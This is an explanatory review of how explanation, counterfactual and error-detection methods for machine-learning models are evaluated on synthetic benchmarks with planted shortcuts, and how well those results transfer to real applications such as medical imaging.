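# How explanation, counterfactual and error-detection methods validated on synthetic tasks perform in real applications

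## Why these methods are first tested on artificial problems

A machine-learning model learns its rule from examples, and a large neural network stores that rule in millions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. Researchers have built tools that explain a model's decisions, show what change to an input would have altered a decision, or find the inputs a model gets wrong. Developers usually test such a tool first on an artificial problem, where they know the correct explanation or the true list of errors (the "ground truth") and can score the tool's output against it. A good score shows that the tool works on that problem, but anyone who wants to use it on a hospital's or a bank's model also needs the result to transfer to real data and tasks.

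### Three families of methods

Explanation methods give reasons for a decision. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. For a bank's credit model, the scores might show that an applicant's salary counted heavily in their favour and their existing debts slightly against them. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. Other methods score concepts, which are attributes a person would recognise. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer model that first predicts whether a lesion shows dots or streaks and then weighs those findings, so that a doctor can check both steps. A third kind ranks training examples. For an email sent to the spam folder, it returns the earlier emails that contributed most to that decision.

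A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would have led the model to a different output. Someone refused a loan might learn that the model would have approved the same application with a somewhat higher income. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists what people want from such an explanation. The change should flip the decision, be small, affect few features, leave alone what the person cannot alter, and produce a case that resembles real ones. These criteria conflict, and he finds no single best method. Anyone can check that the decision flips by running the model again, but it is much harder to check whether the altered applicant resembles a real person.

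Error-detection methods look for a model's mistakes, especially groups of inputs where mistakes cluster. For example, models that diagnose skin cancer from photographs sometimes rely on the ink marks that some dermatologists draw next to a lesion, so they perform differently on marked and unmarked skin. A describable group of inputs is called a slice, however well the model does on it. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), who use the skin cancer example in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, call a slice a blindspot if the model does significantly worse on it.

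### What nobody knows about a real model

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. The timestamp predicts cancer, so the network may use it as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task. A developer who suspects the timestamp can test for this without an attribution method, by comparing the network's output on images with and without it. Attribution methods are needed for shortcuts that nobody suspects, and in those cases there is no known answer to score the methods against.

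Asking people to judge explanations does not make up for the lack of a known answer, because people may reject an explanation that is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model uses, whether or not it looks sensible to people. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A heat map that highlights the cross is correct if the network relies on it, but a user who expects to see the tumour will mark the map as bad. The paper calls the known answer on real data "fundamentally ill-defined" because it depends on what the particular network has learned.

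Could one get the answer out of the model by experiment? In principle yes. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the importance of part *j* of an input as

*g<sub>j</sub>* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *j*),

where *f*(*x*) is the model's output on the input *x*. With a computer-drawn bird this is easy: draw the bird again without its wing. With a photograph, someone has to fill the hole where the wing was, and the model may react to the filling.

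Some scores don't require a known answer, and developers working with real data have to use them, but some of these are unreliable. Average Drop, which is widely used, measures how much confidence the model loses when everything outside the area highlighted by an explanation map is hidden. A map that highlights the entire picture therefore gets the best possible score. On 1,000 real photographs, Domeniconi and colleagues found that a map with the value one half at nearly every pixel scored about as well as genuine methods. Other scores measure how the output changes when the top-ranked features are deleted. Zhou and colleagues point out that this fails when either of two features is enough for the decision, because deleting the first changes nothing and it is therefore scored as useless.

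A developer can list the test images a model got wrong, but blindspots are groups of images, and there are too many possible groups to check. If each image has only twenty yes-or-no properties, and a group can require, exclude or ignore each one, there are about 3.5 billion possible groups. So when a method reports a previously unknown blindspot, it may be a discovery or a false alarm, and the error rate within the reported group does not settle which. As Plumb and colleagues note, if a model is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as though the model always fails on such photos.

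### From hand-built models to real use

Tests differ in how much of the situation researchers control. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale et al., 2021), which introduced the XAI-Bench test suite, says that "there is a trade-off between data realism and ground truth availability."

The most controlled tests use artificial data and a model built by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks so that each network shows one simple behaviour. In one network, the weight on a number depends on a yes-or-no feature, much as salary might count differently in a credit score for older and younger clients. The correct attribution can then be calculated, so any error must come from the method or its code. Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in a popular software library this way. However,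 these networks don't resemble models in use, whose weights are learned rather than set by hand. *AttributionLab* (2023), which also uses fully synthetic settings, concedes that they may look primitive but defends them as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before deployment.

One step towards realism is to keep the artificial data but train the model in the ordinary way. Liu and colleagues draw tables of numbers from a known distribution, compute the label from a known formula and train a model on the result. They can also vary one property at a time. When they raised the correlation between features, explanations generally became less faithful. On a simple linear problem with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9 out of 1. At a correlation of 0.99, LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, scored as much as 90% lower.

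Even when researchers know the formula behind the data, the trained model may have learned a different one. If two columns nearly always move together, a model can use either and predict equally well. An attribution method that correctly identifies the column the model used will then score lower if the formula uses the other column. Lee and colleagues give this as their reason for building networks by hand. Domeniconi and colleagues instead train models on images in which only a geometric shape is meant to distinguish the classes. They place the shapes on busy backgrounds drawn from the same pool for every class, and check that the models reach about 99% accuracy. This makes it reasonable to assume that the models rely on the shape, but it does not show which part of the shape they use.

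Planted tests start from real data or a real model and add one known cause or error, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray or a behaviour deliberately trained into a language model. Zhou and colleagues took real photographs of birds, replaced the labels with coin flips and then altered the images of one class, for example with a watermark. Nothing else in the picture predicts the new label, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the alteration. The images are real, but the researchers know only about the cause they planted. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate on real photographs, because the models probably had blindspots that nobody had planted. In 25 of 90 set-ups, the model also failed to learn some of the blindspots they had tried to plant by mislabelling certain groups of photos.

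Researchers can also test a method without planting a cause, by checking experimentally whether it has correctly identified a natural one. For example, if a user of an error-detection tool concludes that a model fails on "zebras outside", Plumb and colleagues propose collecting new photos of zebras outside and measuring the model's accuracy on them. Such a check can confirm or refute a finding, but it does not show how much the method missed. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) place tests with known answers in the fourth of five tiers of evidence. To reach the fifth and highest tier, a method's output must lead to an intervention, such as a laboratory experiment or a randomised field trial, whose result confirms it.

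In real use, nobody has a known answer to check the method against, so evaluators measure whether people do their work better with the tool than without it. This tests what the tool is for, but if people do no better, the method may have been wrong, correct but badly presented, or correct about something that did not matter to the task.

### Three levels of evaluation

A second way to classify tests is by who takes part in them. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the standard version in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and Stefanowski (2026) still uses it.

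Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a proxy task, which is something measurable that stands in for the real purpose, such as scoring a heat map against a known answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the general type of explanation, but they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

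In human-grounded evaluation, people, often lay people, do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change. In a survey that Stefanowski describes, 148 people picked the best explanations of how a network recognised animals, and some of their choices correlated strongly with the features they had expected to matter, such as the elephant's trunk. Such preferences measure how sensible an explanation looks, so asking people to predict the model's output is a better test of whether the explanation conveys anything about the model.

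In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers measure whether explanations help them do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the comparison to include explanations written by other people, which is a demanding baseline.

The levels only roughly correspond to realism. A functionally grounded test can use natural photographs, and a test with human participants can be about imaginary robots. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the claim should match the evaluation, so a claim that a method helps doctors should be tested with doctors. They left open which proxies suit which applications, and few researchers have since collected the human evidence needed to find out. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability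 and found that 128, or 0.7%, included a human study of any kind. According to Stefanowski, functionally grounded tests still dominate.

### What the step to real use assumes

So most of the evidence shows that a method recovers a planted answer, while people want to conclude that they can rely on it for a model whose causes and errors nobody planted. Even failures on artificial tests may not carry over to real applications, though a method that misses a watermark the network must be using inspires little trust elsewhere. In a comparison by Plumb and colleagues, the error-detection method Domino found fewer blindspots than Spotlight on artificial images but more on real photographs, partly because Domino relies on a separate network that was probably trained on pictures more like photographs. Applying test results to real use requires assumptions about the data, the model, the kind of cause,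 how common the cause is, and the user.

Artificial data must resemble real data in the ways that affect the method. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which presents a network trained on artificial tables to estimate feature importance, is one of the few papers to compare the two directly. The average correlation between columns was 0.140 across 500 of its artificial tables, compared with 0.272 in 11 real datasets. Average skewness, a measure of how lopsided the values are, was 0.911 compared with 2.347. The paper partly attributes the network's less consistent performance on real data to these gaps. Correlation also made explanations worse in Liu and colleagues' tests, so artificial tables with too little of it will tend to make a method look better than it is.

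The model in the test must also be representative of the model in use. A hand-built network plainly is not, and a trained one may not be. Model organisms are models deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour so that tools can be tested on finding it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the training method changed how well these tools appeared to work.

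The real cause must also be of a kind the method can detect. Zhou and colleagues found that success depended strongly on what they had planted, and that heat maps often registered the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even when the network relied on its absence. For error detection, Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blindspots created by mislabelling images resemble those that arise naturally. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to transfer when the real task shares the mechanism behind it. They tested models on checking Sudoku boards, where every row, column and block must be right, and expect the findings to hold for checking official documents, where many conditions must also be met together. They do not expect the numbers to carry over, and warn that their simplified tasks may overestimate performance on real data.

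How common a cause is matters, as well as what kind it is. Planted causes are usually common, and a model usually has only one. Plumb and colleagues found that most of the error-detection methods they tested did worse on rarer, more narrowly defined blindspots, and that all of them did worse when a model had several blindspots. Earlier tests had mostly used models with only one.

The last assumption is about the person using the explanation, who is absent from most synthetic tests. In those tests, a program compares every score with the known answer. In real use, a clinician has little time while a scientist may have hours, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expect them to need different explanations. Measuring these needs is possible in experiments where experts do their own tasks, but not with a synthetic score. Even when a heat map correctly highlights a timestamp in the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist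 still has to work out that the fault is in the model rather than the map.

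## What the known answer in a synthetic test describes

The known answer in a synthetic test can be either data-based, meaning the features that determine the label, or model-based, meaning the features that the trained model uses to compute its output. Researchers know the data-based answer because they wrote the formula for the label. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the two and judge explanations by the model-based answer, even when the model relies on something it should not. Many other tests treat the data-based answer as a description of the model.

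But a trained model may have learned a different rule, as happened in an experiment in *AttributionLab*. A network trained on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge reached 100% accuracy on the training data by using only the objects at the edge. A heat map that ignored the centre would have been faithful to this network, but a test using the data-based answer would have marked it as incomplete. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that either the explanation method or the model may be responsible for a bad score in such a test, and that researchers can't tell which from the score.

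*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) makes the same argument about graph networks, which process nodes and the links between them. It describes five ways in which a network can fail to use the links that the test counts as the correct explanation. In those cases, an explanation method that is faithful to the network cannot find those links.

### Suppressor variables

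The two answers can also differ when the model has learned the task perfectly. Suppose that the label *y* equals a signal *z*, which is either −1 or 1. One sensor picks up the signal plus some background hum, so *x*<sub>1</sub> = *z* + *d*. A second sensor picks up only the hum, so *x*<sub>2</sub> = *d*. The hum averages zero and is independent of the signal. A linear model with weights (1, −1) computes *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> = *z* + *d* − *d* = *z*, so it is always right. The second sensor's reading is independent of the label, but without it the model could not cancel the hum. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

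For the input (3, 2), the hum is 2, the signal is 1, and the model outputs 3 − 2 = 1. Multiplying each weight by its value gives the attribution (3, −2), which adds up to the output and describes the calculation exactly, so it scores 100% under the model-based answer. Under the data-based answer, only *x*<sub>1</sub> matters, so the same attribution scores 60% because two of its five units (ignoring signs) go to *x*<sub>2</sub>. An attribution of (1, 0) scores 100% under the data-based answer but does worse under the model-based one, because it leaves out *x*<sub>2</sub>, without which the model would have output 3.

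*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) introduces this example and derives formulas for what popular methods do in a more general version of it. LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features) all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Counterfactual explanations also change the suppressor. For the input (3, 2), the nearest point at which the model changes its decision is (2.5, 2.5), so half of the recommended change is to the suppressor, even though it is unrelated to the label.

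Looking only at the top-ranked features does not help, because the suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. In the general version, the noise has spread *s*<sub>1</sub> in the informative feature and *s*<sub>2</sub> in the suppressor, with correlation *c* between the two. The best model's weight on the suppressor is then −*c*·*s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub> times its weight on the informative feature. If the correlation is 0.9 and the noise in the informative feature has three times the spread, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large in magnitude.

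Wilming and colleagues also found four methods that give the suppressor a score of exactly zero, all of which use statistics of the training data as well as the model. The simplest, Pattern, takes the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which gives (1, 0) in the sensor example. The derivations cover a linear problem with two features, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the label. If a suppressor carries a little of the signal, its correct score is no longer clear. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found experimentally that many popular methods do badly when suppressors are present, but it also used only linear data.

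*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that suppressors are common in real data. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age, and an attribution method then marks age as important. A doctor might wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk, or that the model is broken. Similarly, a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be using sex to predict performance or to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from some other feature, and the attribution looks the same in both cases.

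Haufe and colleagues therefore want a method to give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature has a statistical association with the label. They call this the statistical association property, and consider it necessary for checking models, for scientific discovery and for choosing interventions. This is convincing for discovery and interventions, but it seems too strong for checking models, because an engineer who wants to know what happens when the second sensor breaks needs an explanation that mentions that sensor. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may just want a list of the features the model uses, and conclude that no single explanation can serve every purpose. The known answer in a synthetic test should therefore match the question its users will ask.

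### Ways to obtain a model-based answer

The main ways to learn what a model uses are to build the network by hand, to intervene on artificial inputs, and to choose a model simple enough to read.

The main network in *AttributionLab* counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and reports the most common one. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small standard image network. Every pixel of a counted colour contributes equally, so a faithful attribution map must give all of them equal weight. Because the correct map is known, the researchers could find out why a method fails. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one. It failed when the blank image was black and passed when it had the true background colour, a slightly lighter shade, but nobody knows the right blank image for a real photograph.

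One failure of this kind refutes the claim that a method works on any network of a given class, but a pass shows only that it works on the network tested. Even a failure may be due to how the network was built. Lee and colleagues ran the same methods on hand-built networks and on networks trained for the same tasks. Most methods did worse on the trained networks, which had not learned the tasks perfectly. But where one feature cancels the effect of another, DeepLIFT, a method based on the network's internal slopes, had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.061 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that their design pushes the internal slopes to exactly zero, while training spreads the cancellation over many neurons. Testing on hand-built networks can therefore make a method look either better or worse than it would in use.

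Researchers who use interventions can train the model in the ordinary way. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who measure importance by removing parts of the input, include inputs with missing parts in the training data. For tables, they restrict each feature to about a hundred levels and lower it by one level. The model does not have to be accurate. Their time-series classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 0.63, but the effect of each removal on its output was still well defined.

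Nine methods were each scored by their overlap with the known answer, where 1 is perfect. On tabular data, the model's plain gradient scored 0.98, against 0.60 for KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) and 0.56 for LIME. No method scored above 0.38 on black-and-white images, and the best score on time series was 0.52.

The gradient's success on tables is less impressive because the known answer there is itself nearly the gradient. It is found by lowering a feature by a hundredth of its range and recording the change in output, which gives nearly the slope of the model. In the sensor example, a small step like this gives importances in proportion to (1, −1), while weight times value gives (3, −2). Both describe the same model correctly, so even a known answer taken from the model depends on how importance is defined. Known answers for hand-built networks also depend on such a choice. Lee and colleagues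 get theirs by resetting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and a different reference value would give different answers.

A method's ranking also depends on how its explanations are compared with the known answer. On the images, LIME came last of six methods on overlap but first on the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME separated the bird from the background well but did not give the right importance to the parts of the bird.

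Akhavan Rahnama prefers the third option, simple models. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of the predicted class are a sum of terms, each a weight times a feature's value, and those terms can serve as the known answer. Researchers can see from them what the model learned, so a bad score comes from the explanation method. But people want explanations for complicated models, and Akhavan Rahnama accepts that success on a logistic regression does not show that a method will work on them. Researchers also have to define the answer separately for each type of model. Suppressors remain a problem too, since one of the sensor model's two weights belongs to a feature unrelated to the label.

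### Deleting features and retraining without them

For a large model trained on real data, none of these options is available, and researchers usually fall back on deletion scores. A common one for text is comprehensiveness. For a text *x* of *L* words, it is

κ = 1/(*L* + 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its top *l* words)], summed from *l* = 0 to *L*,

where *f* is the model's output and the explanation decides which words are at the top. Its counterpart, sufficiency, starts from an empty text, adds the top words one by one, and measures how far the output still is from the original. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

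Removing words from a sentence or filling a hole in a photograph produces an input unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model may react to that strangeness. *AttributionLab* measured how much this matters by giving its hand-built network extra channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. It ranked explanation methods by how well they matched the known answer and by three deletion-type scores, then calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

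| Score | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Trained networks often produce unpredictable outputs for unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand column is probably closer to real use. In that column, the ranking by insertion, which adds pixels in order of importance, was almost unrelated to the true ranking.

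Retraining is meant to solve this problem by getting the model used to images with missing features. In the best-known version, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), researchers delete the top-ranked features from every image, train a new model on the altered images and measure how much accuracy falls. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the new model may not represent the one being explained. If two features carry the same information and the original model used only one, the new model can use the other. Accuracy then stays the same, so a faithful explanation gets a bad score.

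Both scores also reward methods for crediting suppressors, as Haufe and colleagues stress. If the hum in the sensor example follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, setting *x*<sub>2</sub> to zero reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to 84%. Retraining without *x*<sub>2</sub> also gives 84%, because the new model has only the noisy sensor. Neither score can therefore provide the data-based answer.

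A further problem is that an explanation method can directly optimise any score that needs only the model and the input. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their program ranks the words one at a time, keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step, and returns the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. It scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for a random ranking, and was slightly faster than LIME.

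Zhou and Shah found little sign that such a method exploits the score without explaining anything, although one would expect it to. It also did reasonably well on most of the other deletion-type scores, and they recommend using it. They then tested it against known answers by training models on reviews with random labels and planted words that revealed the label. When the planted text was a single word, the search found it every time. When it was a sentence added to every review, the search found 67% of the planted words, compared with 72% for LIME and 70% for the plain gradient, which had the worst deletion score of all the real methods (0.218). So a method can score much better than another on deletion without being better at finding what the model uses. Zhou and Shah see the planted test as different in kind, because the explanation method has no access to the answer and cannot optimise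 for it.

### Explanatory inversion

A newer proposal asks whether explanation methods work backwards from the model's output. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this explanatory inversion. Their inversion score is

IS = √[(*R*² + (1 − *F*)²) / 2],

where *F* measures faithfulness by a kind of deletion test. *R*, the reliance on outputs, is the correlation between the change in a feature's attribution and the change in the model's output when someone alters that feature. A score of 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible.

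In one set of synthetic tests, researchers train a model and then, only at test time, add a feature that correlates with the output or the label. In tables with six columns, two of which determine the target, they overwrite one of the other four with a noisy copy of the target. In pictures of circles and squares, they light up a corner pixel in every picture of a square. In sentences that count as positive if they contain "apple" or "banana", they insert a word such as "peach" into 95% of the positive ones. Since the model never learned from the added feature, they expect a good explanation to ignore it.

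The inversion score rose for all 15 combinations of model and method. For SHAP on a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, it rose from 24.0% to 38.2%, while agreement with the known answer fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. For LIME on sentences, it rose only from 58.0% to 58.5%. Tan and colleagues propose a remedy that alters each feature slightly several times and shrinks the feature's attribution if the attribution is unstable. The remedy made the rise in the inversion score 1.8 percentage points smaller on average, but it made the rise larger in four combinations, three of them involving LIME.

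These numbers probably do not measure working backwards. If altering a feature changes the output a lot, a faithful attribution should often change as well, so a high *R* may be a virtue. The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its definition of *R* associates a higher value with less inversion, but in the formula a higher value makes the score worse.

The expected answer may also be wrong, because a bright corner pixel may change the output of a network trained without such pixels, just as unfamiliar colours change the output of *AttributionLab*'s network. Occlusion, one of the methods tested, hides part of the input and measures the change in output. It can therefore credit the pixel only if hiding it changes the output, in which case the credit is faithful to the model. Tan and colleagues also show a real photograph of a dog in which integrated gradients highlights an added pixel. To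 tell whether that is an error, one would have to remove the pixel and check whether the network's output stays the same.

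## Planted shortcuts in image classifiers

An added feature is a fair test of an explanation only if the model uses it, and researchers can arrange this by planting the feature before they train the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to test whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what it is. They imagine an engineer who has to check a model that detects knee arthritis before a hospital adopts it. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

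### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five bone-age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted two signals they count as visible, a small tag with the letters "MGH" and a pair of vertical stripes, and one they count as non-visible, a blurred background. They pasted the tag onto every training image of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, and then trained the model as usual.

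They then checked whether the model had picked up the signal, using what they call the spurious score:

*S* = P( *f*(*x* with the signal) = *j*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ),

where *f*(*x*) is the class the model predicts for a clean image *x*, and *j* is the class that carried the signal in training. Suppose the model puts 100 clean hands into other age groups, and pasting the tag onto them moves 90 into the pre-puberty group. The score is then 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 on one of the signals. A normal model must score below 0.1 on all three signals and for every class.

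The known answer in this test assigns all the importance to the tag. But a high score proves only that the tag is enough to change the decision, and the model may still use the bones when a tag is present.

### Results for three types of explanation

For heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues compare pairs of maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They use three measures:

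- **Known shortcut:** they compare the shortcut model's map of an image containing the signal with the known answer. A high value is good.
- **Unknown shortcut:** they compare the shortcut model's map of a clean image with a normal model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm:** they compare the two models' maps of an image containing the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model looks as if it used the shortcut too.

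These are the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
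| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlight a tag fairly well but barely highlight a blur. They also tend to highlight a tag that the model does not use. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to a map that highlights only the tag, compared with 0.71 for models that did rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore very weak evidence that the model relies on it.

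Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but their results for unknown shortcuts are hard to interpret. Except for guided backpropagation, the methods produced maps that were only weakly similar to those of a sound model, which should be a warning sign. However, the maps of two sound models may differ just as much. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same network twice on the same chest X-rays, and the SmoothGrad maps of the two copies had a similarity of only 0.18 on one dataset and 0.27 on another. In any case, the engineer has only one model and no sound version to compare it with.

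The second type of explanation, TCAV, estimates how strongly a model's score for a class depends on a concept, which the user defines by collecting images that show it. When the researchers supplied the shortcuts as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they supplied only six clinical concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist, a statistical test did not distinguish the shortcut models from the normal ones. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. A related method, ACE, finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, so the user doesn't have to guess the shortcut. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

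The third type ranks training examples by their influence on a decision. When the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked examples for a shortcut model contained it too, even when the signal was the blur. The engineer would still have to choose a test image with the signal and notice what the examples have in common. A standard quality score for these rankings is the share of top examples that come from the test image's own class. This score rose when the model used a shortcut, so a high score could lead her to trust a defective model.

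### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
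|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. The uninformed group gave it a median rating of 3 with any type of explanation and 4 with none. With training examples, they also gave the normal model a 3, so those examples seem to have lowered confidence in general. SmoothGrad and TCAV may have made them slightly more suspicious of the shortcut model specifically, but a median of 3 is not low enough to stop anyone from using it.

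### Why a test with a known shortcut is too easy

In the known-shortcut test, the examiner chooses an image that contains the signal, requests the map for the class associated with that signal, and knows where on the map to look. For TCAV, the examiner also supplies the concept. An auditor who does not know the shortcut can get these choices right only by luck. If one image in a hundred has a tag, an auditor who inspects 50 maps at random has a 61% chance of seeing no tagged image. Even if one turns up, the map may be for the wrong class, and a highlighted tag could be a false alarm.

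An auditor who does suspect the tag can compute the spurious score and hardly needs a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues accordingly conclude from their results only that explanations can confirm a model's reliance on a visible signal the user already has in mind.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these measures are hard to interpret and that some methods do carry information about unknown shortcuts. They replace the human auditor with a separate classifier. For each planted signal (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they train 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then train the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and test whether it can tell which explanations from the remaining 30 of each come from shortcut models. The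 Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where 0.5 is chance.

The idea comes from information theory. An ideal classifier's loss would equal one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures in bits how much the two sets of explanations differ. Real classifiers were not ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

Their strongest objection to the earlier measures comes from invented heat maps. One set was ideal, with all the emphasis on the stripe whenever the model used it, and the other was pure noise. The known-shortcut measure barely separated them, with scores of 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise. On the divergence measure, the scores were 0.823 and 0.512. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity below 0.001 for two random images, so structural similarity evidently depends heavily on how one prepares the maps.

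With real methods, all scores were above 0.5, but the ranking of methods changed with the dataset. On one set of shapes, ranked training examples scored highest for all three signals (0.80 to 0.89). On the other, integrated gradients scored 0.99 to 1.00, while concept extraction scored 0.57 to 0.72. For the planted square, the classifier was right every time, even on clean images from classes that had never carried the square. Those heat maps had a similarity of 0.83 on the unknown-shortcut measure, which would suggest that nothing was wrong.

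The two results are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues measure how different the maps look, while Cardozo and colleagues test whether any statistical difference exists and accept that a person often could not see it. The second result does not support the claim that the shortcut was unknown, because the classifier was trained on 70 models with exactly the same planted signal. An auditor with a single suspect model has no such training set. The classifier may also have detected some side effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the shortcut. A fairer test for an auditor's purposes would train the classifier on models with stripes and test it on models with squares.

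### Forcing a model to use the planted feature

Adebayo and colleagues left the labels intact, so their shortcut models could have used the bones as well as the tag. Zhou and colleagues had found this problem in an earlier test with a planted shortcut, which Adebayo and others published in 2020. In that test, the background of a photograph perfectly predicted whether it showed a dog or a bird. A model trained on those photographs could reach high accuracy by using the animal, the background, or both, so a correct map would not necessarily highlight only the background.

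Their own coin-flip labels close this gap and are one case of a more general method. Zhou and colleagues keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, so a model that doesn't use the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. The score is the share of total absolute attribution that falls on the region where the planted feature can appear, and it should be close to 100%.

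With *r* at 0.5, the coin flip, they trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, planting a blur, a change of brightness, a shift in hue, noise or a watermark in the images. Seventy networks reached 95% accuracy, and on these none of the five heat-map methods consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the planted region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, where a random map would get 40%. Attribution should also have shifted to the planted feature as a network's accuracy rose during training, but it clearly did so only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP was also better at finding more conspicuous watermarks, although people need the most help with inconspicuous ones.

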